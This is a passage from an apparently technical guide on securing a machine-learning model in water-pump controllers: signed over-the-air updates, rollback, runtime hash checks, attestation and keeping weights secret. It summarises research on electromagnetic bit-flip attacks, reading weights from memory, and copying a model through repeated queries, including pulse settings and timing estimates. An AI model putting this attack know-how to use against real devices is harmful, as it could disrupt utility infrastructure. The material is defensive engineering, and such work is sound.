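1. Stop all signing with the stolen key and warn the pumps' owners to pause updates.
2. Create a new key in an HSM, and have the root key's holders sign a list that replaces the old one.
3. Sign the approved models again with the new key.
4. Send each pump the new signature for its installed model, then the new key list.
5. Compare the model in every pump with the maker's records, and replace any that differ.

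The order in step 4 matters because if the new list arrives first and the pump restarts, the firmware will reject its model and switch to the fallback controller. The weights haven't changed, so the maker can send just the 4,627-byte signature, which takes five seconds instead of almost two minutes. The backup copy needs a new signature too.

A pump that is out of radio contact will keep trusting the stolen key until someone reaches it. A thief can also bypass the maker's signing tool and set a release's security counter to 64, which would use up all the pump's fuses. The controller should therefore limit how far one release can raise the counter, for instance to three steps.

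A stolen firmware key is harder to recover from, because malicious firmware can report a false hash and ignore the new key list. A technician may have to visit each suspect pump and reload its firmware from a trusted copy, or replace the controller if the malicious firmware blocks access.

The root key needs a spare as well. Some chips can store hashes of several root keys and have a fuse to disable each one. The maker can install the spare key's hash at the factory and keep the private key in a different HSM in another building. If the chip has room for only one hash and the root key is stolen, the maker has to replace the chip in every pump.

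## Deliver updates over the air and recover from a bad one

An over-the-air update sends new software or a new model to a device over a network, so no technician has to visit. The pump's updates have to work over a slow radio link, and a failed update must not leave the tank without a controller. The utility also needs to be able to restore the old model, because a new one can pass every signature check and still run the pump badly.

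### Who releases an update and who installs it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has designed SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), an update system for small devices. In *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), an author builds the software and its manifest, which is signed metadata listing what an update contains, which devices it is for and how to install it. The author passes both to the device's operator, who decides when to deploy the update. For security reasons, the author does not have permission to upload them to the update server or start an update. A program called a status tracker records which devices have the update and which are still waiting for it.

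For the pump, the maker is the author and the water utility is the operator, so someone who breaks into the maker's computers can't start an update at the plant.

The signature protects the manifest, which contains the hash of the new file. A server or radio relay that carries the update therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, since an attacker who controls it can block the update but can't change it unnoticed. This protection also lets the control centre broadcast one copy to all 50 pumps, and any device that the manifest doesn't cover will reject it.

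### What a manifest contains

In *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) define the manifest as a kind of short script. They observe that nearly all updates consist of a few operations, such as copying data, comparing a hash with an expected value and running code. A device that supports only these operations needs little code to read a manifest, which matters when that code is part of the bootloader.

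| Part | What it is | In an update to the pump's model |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The container for everything else | About 5 KB without the model |
| Authentication block | A hash of the manifest, with one or more signatures or authentication codes | The maker's ML-DSA-87 signature |
| Sequence number | A number that rises with each new manifest; the device rejects a lower one | 18 |
| Components | The pieces of code or data that the update can change | The two areas of flash that hold models |
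| Conditions | Tests that change nothing on the device | Right maker, right board, right hash |
| Directives | Actions | Fetch the model into the unused area |

The envelope can also hold text for human readers. The manifest contains only a hash of that text, so the control centre can remove the text before transmission without invalidating the signature. The authentication block can hold several signatures, which helps manufacturers move to a quantum-resistant algorithm.

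The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved draft 33 of the format as a Proposed Standard. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, a status page with entries up to August 2026, lists draft 37 as still waiting for publication because a document it refers to is not ready. The approval makes large changes unlikely, but a maker who adopts the format now should record which draft its code follows. The IESG has also approved an extension for encrypting updates that specifically covers machine-learning models, which a utility could use if it is concerned about what the weights reveal.

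### Two slots and a slow link

The pump controller has two storage areas, called A/B slots, so that it can write a new release while the old one stays usable. Each slot holds one copy of the firmware and one model, and together with the bootloader they fill the flash. An update from model 1.2 to 1.3 changes only one area:

| Area of flash | Size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 32 KB | In use | In use |
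| Slot A, firmware | 140 KB | In use | In use |
| Slot A, model | 100 KB | 1.2, in use | 1.2, kept as a backup |
| Slot B, firmware | 140 KB | Older copy | Older copy |
| Slot B, model | 100 KB | 1.1, blocked by the security counter | 1.3, in use |

The firmware in slot A can use the model in slot B because weights are just data. But Moran explains that firmware on many small devices runs only at one address, so either the bootloader has to swap the two copies or the maker has to build a separate version for each slot.

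The model takes about 107 seconds to send, and the firmware and model together take about 256 seconds, not counting packet headers, repeated packets or the pump's ordinary traffic. If the update may use only a quarter of the link, so that the control centre can keep polling, the model takes about seven minutes. Sending the model to 50 pumps one after another at full speed takes an hour and a half, so a broadcast is attractive even if some pumps miss packets and need them resent.

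### Installing and starting a new model

Moran and colleagues divide installation into five steps. For model 1.3 they could work as follows:

1. **Verify the manifest's signature.** The controller does this before it reads any other part, so that unsigned data never reaches the code that interprets manifests.
2. **Check that the update applies.** The controller compares the maker, board and interface number with its own, and checks the sequence number.
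3. **Fetch the model.** The controller writes each packet to slot B as it arrives, because it has no flash for a temporary copy. Model 1.2 keeps running the pump.
4. **Install it.** Some devices now copy or unpack the file. The pump's model is already in place, so there is nothing to do.
5. **Verify the result.** The controller hashes what is actually in flash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. It also checks the model's own signature, compatibility fields and security counter.

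The controller erases slot B before it has checked the new file. A failed download therefore leaves the pump without a backup model but doesn't affect the model in use. Some chips also pause while they erase flash, so the maker has to check that a download can't delay a control cycle.

Starting the new model takes three more steps:

1. **Verify the model.** The firmware repeats the checks from step 5 at every start.
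2. **Load it.** A device that runs models from RAM copies the weights there. The pump's firmware reads them from flash.
3. **Start using it.** The firmware passes the sensor readings to the model.

Hashing the model takes about 47 ms, but checking a signature can take far longer. *TinyContainer* (Buil, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how long two 64 MHz boards took to load the signed metadata for a small program. One needed 91 ms and the other 8.8 seconds, mainly because the slower board's operating system didn't use its cryptographic hardware. Without cryptography, both took under 20 ms. On the pump, 8.8 seconds is 88 control cycles, so a signature check that slow would have to run in small pieces between cycles.

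Their system can also keep a network's structure in the device's software and take only the weights from an update, as the pump could. But the device then supports only one structure at a time, so adding a layer also requires a firmware update.

The update code also takes up storage. RIOT-ML is an open-source toolkit that combines an operating system for small devices, a model compiler and SUIT updates. Huckelberry and colleagues reported that its networking, SUIT and cryptographic code took up about 55 KB, or almost 40% of the pump's firmware area. They warned in 2024 that outside developers had not yet examined the toolkit thoroughly, and that its many functions could give attackers more to exploit.

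### Sending only what changed

A delta update contains only the differences between the old file and the new one, which matters most on slow networks. *Incremental firmware update over-the-air for low-power IoT devices over LoRaWAN* (De Simone, Turvani and Riente, 2025) describes sending full firmware images over that long-range radio network as often impractical. For models, *TinyMLDelta Brings Safe, Lightweight Updates to Edge AI* describes a tool that the engineer Felix Galindo built because developers rarely update models already in use on microcontrollers.

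The saving depends on how the maker retrains the model. *SwarmUpdate* (2025) tested updates to an image classifier on a swarm of robots. A full update took 240 packets. Freezing most of the layers and retraining only the rest cut this to as few as 64. If the pump's maker retrains only a final layer of 10,000 weights, the changes take about 10 seconds to send. With the manifest and signature, the total falls from about 112 seconds to 16.

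Quantisation can eliminate this saving. A weight of 0.834 is stored as 83 with a step size of 0.01, but as 76 with a step size of 0.011. A new step size for a layer can therefore change most of its integers even if training did not change the weights. The maker has to freeze the step sizes and offsets along with the weights.

A delta also needs more checks than a complete file. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for updating large models in data centres and offers a delta format based on XOR, an operation that flips selected bits. Changing a weight from 83 to 86, for example, requires a delta of 5, since 83 XOR 5 is 86. But 86 XOR 5 is 83, so applying the same delta twice restores the old weight without raising an error. A controller that loses power partway through an update and restarts the update from the beginning could end up with a mixture of old and new weights.

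Miles deals with this by checking that each computer has the right starting version, then checking the resulting weights rather than the delta. If either check fails, no computer loads the new weights. The pump can do the same with signed hashes of models 1.2 and 1.3. It should also write the result to slot B and leave slot A untouched, so that a restart always begins from a complete copy of 1.2.

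Each delta works from only one starting version. If the 50 pumps run three versions of the model, the maker has to build and test three deltas, and still needs the full file for a pump with a damaged copy. For a single pump that gets two models a year, saving 96 seconds is hardly worth this work. Deltas become worthwhile on a slower or more expensive link, or for a much larger model.

A device could also change its software while it runs, which avoids a restart. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, warn that old and new code may then run together and produce wrong results. Their method, designed for devices with unreliable power, finds the tasks that depend on each other and blocks entry to that part of the program until it has updated them all. They tested it in simulation, using time and energy measurements from a real microcontroller.

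The pump's solution is simpler because it holds two complete models. The firmware finishes a control cycle with the old one, changes a single record of which model to use, and starts the next cycle with the new one.

### Releasing the model in stages

A plant shouldn't install a new model on every pump as soon as it arrives. The utility could use this procedure:

1. **Test bench.** Staff install the update on a spare controller connected to a simulated tank, using the same radio equipment as in the field. They cut the power during the download, then practise returning to the old model.
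2. **Approval.** The plant's operations manager reviews the test report, the reason for the change and the plan for reversing it. Some plants also have to consider recertification.
3. **Maintenance window.** The pumps can download the model in advance, but they switch to it at an agreed time, in dry weather and with someone able to reach the site.
4. **First devices.** Two of the 50 pumps switch.
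5. **Health check.** The utility compares their behaviour with limits that it set beforehand.
6. **Wider release.** Ten more pumps switch, then the rest. A failure at any stage stops the release.

The water level matters when choosing the window. At full speed, the pump raises the water by 30 mm a minute, so starting one metre below the high-level switch gives staff about 33 minutes to respond, even if the new model keeps the pump at that speed.

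The first two pumps should differ as much as possible. If a fault affects only one site, perhaps because of an unusual sensor, two pumps chosen at random have a 4% chance of including that site. The site with the oldest sensor and the one with the most variable inflow are better choices.

SUIT has draft commands for parts of this procedure. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) defines a directive that makes a device wait for permission, a certain time of day or another device's version number. The pump's firmware could withhold permission until it receives the utility's signed statement for that pump. The pump has no trustworthy clock, so waiting for a set time is less useful, and the control centre should send the order to switch instead.

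Making an update wait for another device's version could enforce the release order, but a version number shows only that the first pump installed the model, not that the model works. An update can also wait forever. Moran and Takayama recommend that operators be able to see why a device is waiting, and that each site decide in advance how to cancel a wait and whether it continues after a restart. All these commands are optional. A device has to reject the whole manifest if it contains a command the device doesn't support, so the maker needs to know which commands each pump supports.

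### Running the new model without control

Before the first pumps switch to the new model, they can run it without letting it control the motor. The fusion researchers at MAST Upgrade did this with their networks. The pumps can do it too, because both models are in flash and running them one after the other takes 40 ms of the 100 ms cycle. The firmware should write the old model's speed to the motor drive before running the new model, so that a slow or faulty calculation can't delay the command.

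The controller calculates 864,000 pairs of speeds a day. Storing them at two bytes a pair would take 1.7 MB, over three times the size of its flash. Instead, it can count how many differences there are of each size and save the sensor readings for the 20 largest. Engineers then have to decide which model was right in those 20 cases. The maker presumably retrained the model to change something, so a large difference isn't necessarily a fault.

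A trial can also be too short to include a storm. If storms fall on ten days a year, scattered at random, a two-week trial has a 68% chance of including none. The utility can extend the trial until a storm arrives, or replay recorded storms on the test bench, which is quicker but covers only the storms on record.

When the trial ends, the new model can take over gradually. At first, the firmware might keep the new model's speed setting within five percentage points of the old model's. This limits the harm from a mistake and, unlike the silent trial, shows how the tank responds to the new model's commands.

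The health check should continue for some time after the new model has full control. The pump passes if it misses no control cycles, keeps the water within its normal levels and never uses the fallback controller. Until the control centre confirms the result, the firmware treats the new model as provisional and returns to the old one if a check fails.

Losing radio contact is harder to interpret. After a firmware update, it may mean that the new firmware broke the radio, so returning to the old copy is sensible. A model-only update does not change the radio code, so the cause is more likely to be the weather or a problem with the mast.

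### Sites with no internet connection

A utility that keeps its control network off the internet can still use the same signed updates. Moran and colleagues allow the payload to travel inside the envelope, so one file contains the manifest, signature and model. The utility downloads this file on an office computer, checks its signature there, and moves it to the control network on a USB drive. The control centre can then send the file by radio as usual.

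If a pump has no radio either, a technician can bring the file on a laptop. Transferring the model over an ordinary serial cable at 115,200 bits per second takes about nine seconds. The controller runs the same checks as for a radio update. Those checks don't protect the laptop, so the technician should use one that never connects to the office network or the internet.

An isolated pump also can't detect that a newer release exists. It will reject a manifest older than the one it has, but if it runs model 1.2 and the technician brings 1.3, it will accept 1.3 even if the maker has already replaced that with 1.4. The technician should compare the manifest's sequence number with a list that the maker sends separately, and bring back a record of what each pump now runs.

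### Power loss and broken firmware

Moran and colleagues require that a device can resume an interrupted update or apply it again. If the pump loses power during a download, model 1.2 is still intact in slot A. The controller can record its progress every few kilobytes, then continue from the last record when power returns.

The riskiest moment is the switch, when the controller changes its record of which model to use. It should keep two copies of this record, each with a counter and a checksum, and always overwrite the older copy. If power fails during the write, the damaged copy fails its checksum and the controller uses the other one. The records also need space in flash, which the two slots have already filled, so the maker has to keep the firmware a few kilobytes below 140 KB.

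Some devices recover without a second slot. *Advancing Control Electronics for Next-Generation Astronomical Fiber Robotic Positioners* (2026) describes a telescope instrument with about 1,500 circuit boards, which engineers update through a shared cable. The bootloader writes the new program over the old one and verifies a checksum. If the update fails, the board waits for another copy. This is reasonable for a telescope, where a waiting board does no harm. After a failed update, a pump with only one slot would have no controller until the next copy arrived. The checksum, like an unsigned hash, detects only accidental damage.

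In the attack on Polish wind and solar farms, a corrupted firmware update made RTUs restart endlessly. A second slot that holds the old firmware can break such a loop. The bootloader counts how often the new firmware restarts before confirming that it works, and returns to the old copy after the third time. This could have brought the RTUs back even without a signature check, as long as the attackers had left the old copy alone. But they had a working login and could have uploaded the bad file to both slots. The signature check is therefore still the main defence against an attack, though the restart counter also helps recover from faulty updates sent by mistake.

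### When the firmware and model don't match

Banegas and colleagues list an attack in which someone sends a device a genuine update meant for incompatible hardware. SUIT prevents this with identifiers for the device's maker and class. Moran and colleagues suggest changing the operating system's class identifier whenever its interface to other software changes. The pump's interface number serves the same purpose for the model.

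An update that changes both the firmware and the model is harder. Suppose new firmware adds a fourth reading, and a new model needs it. The pump has to install both, because the old model doesn't fit the new firmware and the old firmware rejects the new model. SUIT calls parts that must be updated together a component set. A device that supports these sets should check that the manifest covers every part.

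The pump writes the new firmware and model to slot B, verifies both, and switches to them with a single restart. If anything fails before the restart, slot A still has a matching pair. If the new pair fails its health check, the controller should return to the old firmware and model together. Sending both takes 256 seconds instead of 107 and replaces both backups, so the maker should avoid changing the interface without good reason.

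### Going back to an older model

Suppose model 1.3 passes every test, runs well for six weeks, and then lets the water in the tank rise too high during a storm. Its signature is valid and its file is undamaged. The utility wants to go back to model 1.2, but the controller is designed to reject old releases.

The conflict disappears if the controller treats the order of updates separately from the safety of their contents. Sequence numbers apply to manifests rather than models, so the maker can follow manifest 18 with a manifest 19 that specifies model 1.2 for the pump. An attacker can't make the same change by replaying manifest 17, because its number is too low.

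The model's security counter indicates whether the maker still considers that model safe enough to run. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) similarly describes rollback protection in cars as a rule that firmware must meet or exceed a defined security baseline. Models 1.2 and 1.3 have the same counter, so either may run. Model 1.1 has a lower counter and stays blocked even if a new manifest lists it.

| Situation | What the utility and maker do | Does the controller accept it? |
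|---|---|---|
| Model 1.3 fails its health check | Nothing; the controller returns to 1.2 by itself | Yes, because it hasn't yet stored the new sequence number |
| Model 1.3 proves worse after six weeks | The maker signs manifest 19 for model 1.2 | Yes, because 19 is higher than 18 and the security counter is high enough |
| The only older model is 1.1 | The maker corrects the fault and releases a new model | Not 1.1; the fallback controller runs the pump in the meantime |

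The first case depends on when the controller stores the new sequence number. Moran and colleagues let a device choose the next most recent valid manifest if the latest one fails, but leave the exact policy to the designer. The pump should store number 18 only after the update passes the health check. An attacker who can make the check fail could then keep the pump on model 1.2, but couldn't force it back to a model the maker has blocked.

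The second case is quick if slot A still contains model 1.2. The manifest can include a condition that skips the download if the stored model's hash matches the expected one. The control centre then sends only the manifest and signature, which takes less than six seconds. Until they arrive, operators should run the pump on the fallback controller, especially if the storm isn't over.

The SUIT draft allows makers to use the date and time as a manifest's sequence number, but the number then depends on the signing computer's clock. If that clock is ten years fast, a pump that accepts the manifest will reject every correctly dated one for the next decade. As with the security counter, the signing tool should refuse a number far above the last one.

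Slot A keeps model 1.2 only until the next download. The maker and the utility should both archive every approved model with its signature, test report and matching firmware version. If the maker has to replace its signing key because the old one was stolen, it also needs to re-sign the archived models. Otherwise, the pumps may reject the model the utility tries to restore during a storm.

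## Detect tampering while the device runs, and prove what ran

A model that passes its start-up check can still change in the months before the next restart, because the flash wears out or someone breaks into the controller. A change in RAM disappears at restart, so a start-up check will never find it.

The controller therefore has to keep checking the model while the pump runs. The utility also needs evidence that the checks ran, because malware on the controller could skip them and report that they passed.

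### What each kind of check detects

| Check | Accidental bit flips | Deliberate changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum, such as CRC-32 | Almost all | Only careless ones |
| Error-correcting memory | Typically corrects one per memory word and detects two | None that someone makes by writing to memory normally |
| Plain hash, such as SHA-256 | All | All, if the attacker can't replace the stored hash |
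| Keyed hash | All | All, if the attacker can't get the key |

A CRC-32 checksum is quick to calculate, but an attacker who changes the data can adjust four other bytes to keep the result the same. Error-correcting memory calculates new check bits on every write, so a malicious weight looks as valid as a good one. A keyed hash (a message authentication code built from a hash function) is useful when the controller has to store the expected result somewhere an attacker can write.

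The pump should use error-correcting memory if its chip has it, because the correction takes no processor time. It should also use the plain hash already in the model's signed metadata.

### Hashing the model in slices

Hashing the whole model at once could delay the pump's next speed command, so the firmware can hash 1 KB per control cycle instead. This works because SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and keeps only a small running result between them. At an assumed 40 processor cycles per byte, hashing the 100 KB model takes about 37 ms of processor time. Each 1 KB slice takes 0.37 ms, and a full pass takes 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds.

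A measurement on similar hardware suggests allowing more time. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects models on microcontrollers, tested on a board with the same clock speed, flash and RAM as the pump controller. Checking and decrypting a model took 19.32 ms with 5 KB of encrypted weights and 76.57 ms with 39.5 KB, an increase of about 1.7 ms for each extra KB.

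| Processor cycles per byte | Whole model | One 1 KB slice |
|---|---|---|
| 40, assumed | 37 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 50, as assumed earlier for start-up | 47 ms | 0.47 ms |
| About 180, measured with decryption | 170 ms | 1.7 ms |

Hashing alone should be faster than the last row shows, but even at the last row's speed, a slice uses only a small part of the 80 ms that inference leaves free. The firmware needs the same check, and adding its 140 KB brings a full pass to 24 seconds.

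### Changes made between checks

With one hash for the whole model, the controller can detect a change only at the end of a pass. If a weight changes just after the check has read it, detection can take almost 20 seconds. A signed list of 100 separate slice hashes halves that delay and takes up 3.2 KB. At full speed the pump raises the water by 10 mm in 20 seconds, so either method is fast enough for this tank.

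Malware can also exploit the delay by changing a slice after each check and restoring it before the next, which checks in a fixed order would never catch. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that periodically checks a few selected layers of a language model, so the chance of evading it depends on the number of rounds. If the pump controller checked one random slice per cycle, it would have a 63% chance of finding a single altered slice within 10 seconds and a 99% chance within 46. Shuffling the order for each pass works better, because the controller still checks every slice once per pass.

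A wrong speed that lasts for one control cycle adds at most 0.05 mm of water. But on a press or a robot arm, one wrong command may injure someone, and a periodic check can't prevent that. *SILK* (2026) describes a stricter method for language-model chips. It uses a circuit, which a pump controller's chip lacks, to check the data as it arrives from memory and hold back the output until the whole check is complete. The check bits sit inside the quantised weights and worsened the models' average prediction score by less than 0.4%.

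After a failed check, the fallback controller should take over, as it does at start-up. The firmware should also save the damaged slice before anyone reloads the model. Sending the 1 KB slice to the control centre takes about a second. A single flipped bit suggests failing memory, while a whole row of new weights looks more like an attack.

### What one electromagnetic pulse does to a model

An attacker who can reach the circuit board may be able to change weights without logging in. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) tested this in *The Weight of a Bit*, using a commercial pulse generator mounted on a converted 3D printer. They placed a 4 mm probe 1 mm above a 4 MB memory chip and fired a single 300-volt pulse lasting 160 nanoseconds. At the most sensitive spot, this corrupted about 15% of the bytes.

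They loaded four image networks into the chip in 4 MB pieces, using four number formats, and produced 352 damaged versions. They then tested these versions on 4,096 images using an ordinary graphics processor. The table shows how often some of the networks still gave the right answer. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Network and format | Undamaged | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
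|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.2% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.4% |

The pulse flipped 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average in every format, so the difference comes from how much a flipped bit changes a weight. In a floating-point number, the exponent bits set the scale. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.834 turns it into about 3 × 10³⁸, and one such weight can dominate every later calculation. Stored as an 8-bit integer, the same weight is 83. Flipping its most significant bit gives −45, which stands for −0.45, a wrong value but no larger than an ordinary weight.

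Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best balance of accuracy and resistance, but the pump's maker shouldn't rely on that. VGG-11 survived pulses to its middle because one layer has about 100 million weights, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of them. The pump's entire model would fit 40 times into one of the 4 MB pieces, so a pulse could damage all its layers at once.

The experiment used a separate memory chip without error correction, and a microcontroller's built-in flash may react differently. An attacker standing at the pump also has easier options, such as cutting the sensor cable. At most sites, electrical noise from the motor drive is a more likely danger.

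Checking the weights can't catch every fault of this kind. Breier and colleagues describe earlier work in which a pulse made a microcontroller skip one instruction, which changed a network's answer. The weights stayed intact, so their hash would still have matched. The pump controller could run the model twice in each cycle, which takes 40 ms, and compare the speeds. This catches a brief disturbance but not a lasting change to the weights, which would affect both runs.

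### Detecting and repairing flipped weights

An attacker can use a pulse to tamper with a model without knowing its weights, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) also deals with attackers who don't know them. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't remove the need to check them.

Several defences look for flipped bits without hashing the whole model. RADAR, summarised by Breier and colleagues, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1% of attacks, with about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of extra memory. DeepDyve uses a small second network to check the main one's answers. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes performance monitors built into an AI chip, which detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models without reading the weights. Avoiding a full hash matters when a model has millions of weights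 and a tight deadline. The pump controller can hash its whole model every 10 seconds, so there is little reason to use a method that misses 4% of attacks.

Most such methods only raise an alarm, but *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also repairs the weights. It first flips bits in each layer to find the most fragile ones. An error-correcting code then protects the most significant bits in those layers, and its check bits replace the least significant bits of sturdier layers, so the model takes up no more memory. A secret key determines which weights share a code block, so an attacker without the key can't easily concentrate enough errors in one block to defeat the repair.

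In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced an image network's accuracy to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten categories. The repair restored it to 94.9%. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the protected bits were wrong. The tests assumed that errors hit only the protected layers and not the layers holding the check bits, but a real pulse might hit those too.

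Rahaman and colleagues also designed a circuit that detects any single flipped bit as a chip loads a model's weights. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small AI processor, but a maker who buys standard microcontrollers can't add it. Embedding the circuit's check bits changes the model file, so a maker would have to embed them before the acceptance tests.

The pump can run on the fallback controller while the control centre sends a new copy of the weights. This takes less than two minutes, so the pump doesn't need to repair the weights in place.

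### Checking the model from outside

The utility can also check a controller without trusting any of its software. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measured a microcontroller's power use, which varies slightly with a model's weights, as it ran a model on a fixed test input. They recorded 500 runs of the genuine model on that device, then compared five new runs with them. Across 1,600 tests with four models, the method detected every altered model, including some with only four changed weights in the last layer, and raised no false alarms.

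The method needs a new set of recordings for each device and after each model update. It can't distinguish an attack from a failing component or a change in temperature. Malware that recognised the test input could perhaps run the original weights for that input and different ones the rest of the time. The measuring equipment took 96 million samples a second, so the method is better suited to investigating a suspect pump than to permanent use at 50 sites.

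### TrustZone-M

Malware that controls the firmware can skip the hash check, so the check should run somewhere the malware can't reach. TrustZone-M divides an Arm-based microcontroller into a Secure World and a Normal World. Code in the Normal World can't read or change Secure memory and can call Secure code only at fixed entry points. Secure code can read all memory.

On the pump controller, the Secure World could hold the hashing code, the expected hash, a signing key and a timer that starts each check. The control program and the model would stay in the Normal World. Malware there could still alter the model, but it couldn't stop the timer, and the next check would find the change.

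The isolation isn't perfect. *M-Step*, by Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, presents a tool for studying software attacks that infer secrets from side effects of the Secure World's operation. The maker should keep the Secure World's code short and patch it like any other firmware.

### Remote attestation of the device and the model

A local check protects the pump, but the control centre still has to trust the result the controller reports. In remote attestation, the control centre sends the controller a random number, called the challenge. Secure code on the controller hashes the installed software and signs the hash and the challenge with the device's own key. The control centre checks the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved releases. An attacker can't replay an old report because it contains the wrong challenge.

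Ordinary attestation covers the firmware and may not identify a separate model. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) describes a method that adds a second report for the model. The chip maker's key signs the first report, which describes the hardware and firmware. The device maker's key signs the second, which gives the model's version, source and hash. The second report also includes a hash of the first, so nobody can combine reports from different devices.

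The two reports total 1,084 bytes and take just over a second to send over the pump's link. All 50 pumps could report in under a minute on a shared channel. Adding a description of the network's layers increased the second report from 537 bytes to between 4,218 and 9,468 bytes. The pump can leave out the description because the hash already identifies the model.

On a 250 MHz microcontroller, generating both reports took 27.8 ms. That figure assumes the factory stored the model's hash, so the device reports the stored value without reading the model. The stored hash shows which model the factory installed but would not reveal any later change to the weights. To detect tampering, a utility needs a slower version, in which the device hashes the model and describes its layers. This took up to six times as long as an inference of 15 to 20 ms.

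The security software for this method occupied 360 KB of flash and 140 KB of RAM. The pump's two storage slots and bootloader already fill its 512 KB of flash, so the pump would need a larger chip or a much smaller attestation program. The reports use ECDSA signatures. A long-lived device may have to replace these with ML-DSA-87, which would add almost 10 seconds to each pair of reports.

### VECODI and proof of execution

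Attestation shows what software a device holds, but not what the device does with it afterwards. Malware could leave the model untouched and send the control centre a false result. A proof of execution closes this gap with a signed statement that a particular program ran from start to finish on the device and produced a particular output.

The obvious way to produce such proofs is to run the whole model in the Secure World. But then the code for running neural networks, which is long and may contain bugs, sits next to the device's keys. VECODI avoids this with a third area, which its designers call Shangri-La. Code there can use the Normal World's memory and libraries, and the Normal World can't interfere with it, but it has no access to the Secure World. It works as follows:

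1. **Provision.** The factory stores a hash of the inference program and its model in the Secure World, with a key for decrypting the secret part of the model.
2. **Authorise.** The model's owner specifies who may run it and how many times.
3. **Create.** The Secure World compares the program and model with the stored hash, locks the Normal World out of their memory, and decrypts the secret weights.
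4. **Execute.** The Secure World checks the user's signed request and turns off interrupts, so that no other code can run. The program then reads the sensor and runs the model. Afterwards, the Secure World erases the working data, locks the memory again and, if requested, signs a proof.
5. **Destroy.** The Secure World erases the decrypted weights and releases the memory.

Kiri and colleagues tested this with a 76 KB image network and encrypted its last three layers, which hold about half of the weights. Their Secure World code had 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for a version that ran the whole model there. Their code also stays the same when the maker changes the model or the sensor. The tests included attempts to read the decrypted weights, replay an old request and exceed the permitted number of runs, and VECODI blocked them all.

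One inference took 1,161.76 ms, 0.83 ms longer than without the protection. The extra time went to switching memory permissions, preparing and erasing the working area, and some bookkeeping. Signing a proof takes another 230 ms, more than two of the pump's control cycles. If the pump waited for a proof before each speed command, every command would be late.

The designers suggest replacing signatures with faster shared-key codes. The device and whoever checks its proofs would then have to trust each other with the key, which is reasonable when the utility owns both. Occasional proofs are another option, but they leave the cycles in between unverified. The pump's maker would also have to confirm that turning off interrupts for 20 ms doesn't disrupt the radio or the motor drive.

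| | Dual attestation | VECODI |
|---|---|---|
| What the control centre learns | Which firmware and model the device holds | That the approved program and model produced this result |
| Processor | 250 MHz | 110 MHz |
| Time | 27.8 ms with a stored hash, much longer with a fresh one | 0.83 ms per inference, plus 230 ms for a proof |
| Where the model runs | Normal World | Protected area between the two worlds |
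| Protects the weights from theft | No | Yes, the encrypted part |

VECODI's proof covers the reading of the sensor, so malware can't substitute a false water level inside the controller. The proof can't detect a false signal on the cable, though. Malware could also change the speed after the model has calculated it, because the motor drive doesn't check proofs. The maker could prevent this by having the protected program write the speed directly to the drive.

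Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their design, including fault injection and power analysis, as well as attacks that only stop the device from working. Fault injection threatens integrity as well as secrecy. VECODI checks the weights when it creates the protected area, which may be once per session. If an injected fault changes some of the weights later, the controller could sign a valid proof for a wrong speed. A pump with VECODI would therefore still need repeated hash checks.

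### Keeping the weights secret

Encryption protects a model in an update file or on a memory chip, but the processor needs the decrypted weights to run it, which can leave them exposed. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used administrator rights on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a much larger AI computer, to read three models from shared memory. He recovered every byte of their weights without exploiting a software flaw. He proposes decrypting the weights on their way into the AI processor, so that main memory never holds a readable copy. He estimates that this would reduce memory speed by 1.6%, but nobody has built a chip that does it.

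Microcontrollers can isolate the decrypted weights with TrustZone-M, but those weights take up RAM. If the maker encrypted the pump's weights, the firmware could no longer read them straight from flash and would need a decrypted copy, which would take up 100 of the 256 KB of RAM. VECODI uses less RAM by encrypting only some layers, but someone who copies the flash can then read the unencrypted layers.

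*IP Protection in TinyML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) protects the whole model by running it in the Secure World one layer at a time. Layers that don't fit stay encrypted on a memory card until the processor needs them. Carefully planning these transfers cut the added running time by 40% on average compared with a simpler version. However, the inference code shares the Secure World with the device's keys, and the design, like VECODI, doesn't cover physical attacks.

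Physical attacks can reveal a model's weights as well as damage them. Breier and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which an attacker could calculate a network's weights almost exactly by flipping the sign bits of values inside it.

### What repeated queries still reveal

An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour without reading the device's memory, by feeding the model many inputs, recording the outputs and training a new model to match them. Huckelberry and colleagues list the ability to query a model among the security risks of small devices.

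The pump's model is especially easy to copy this way. Someone who stole a controller could connect its three sensor inputs to a signal generator, try one combination per control cycle, and record the speed for all 16.8 million possible inputs in about 19 days. If the speed changes smoothly, they could try every eighth value of each reading and estimate the rest, which would take 32,768 combinations and 55 minutes.

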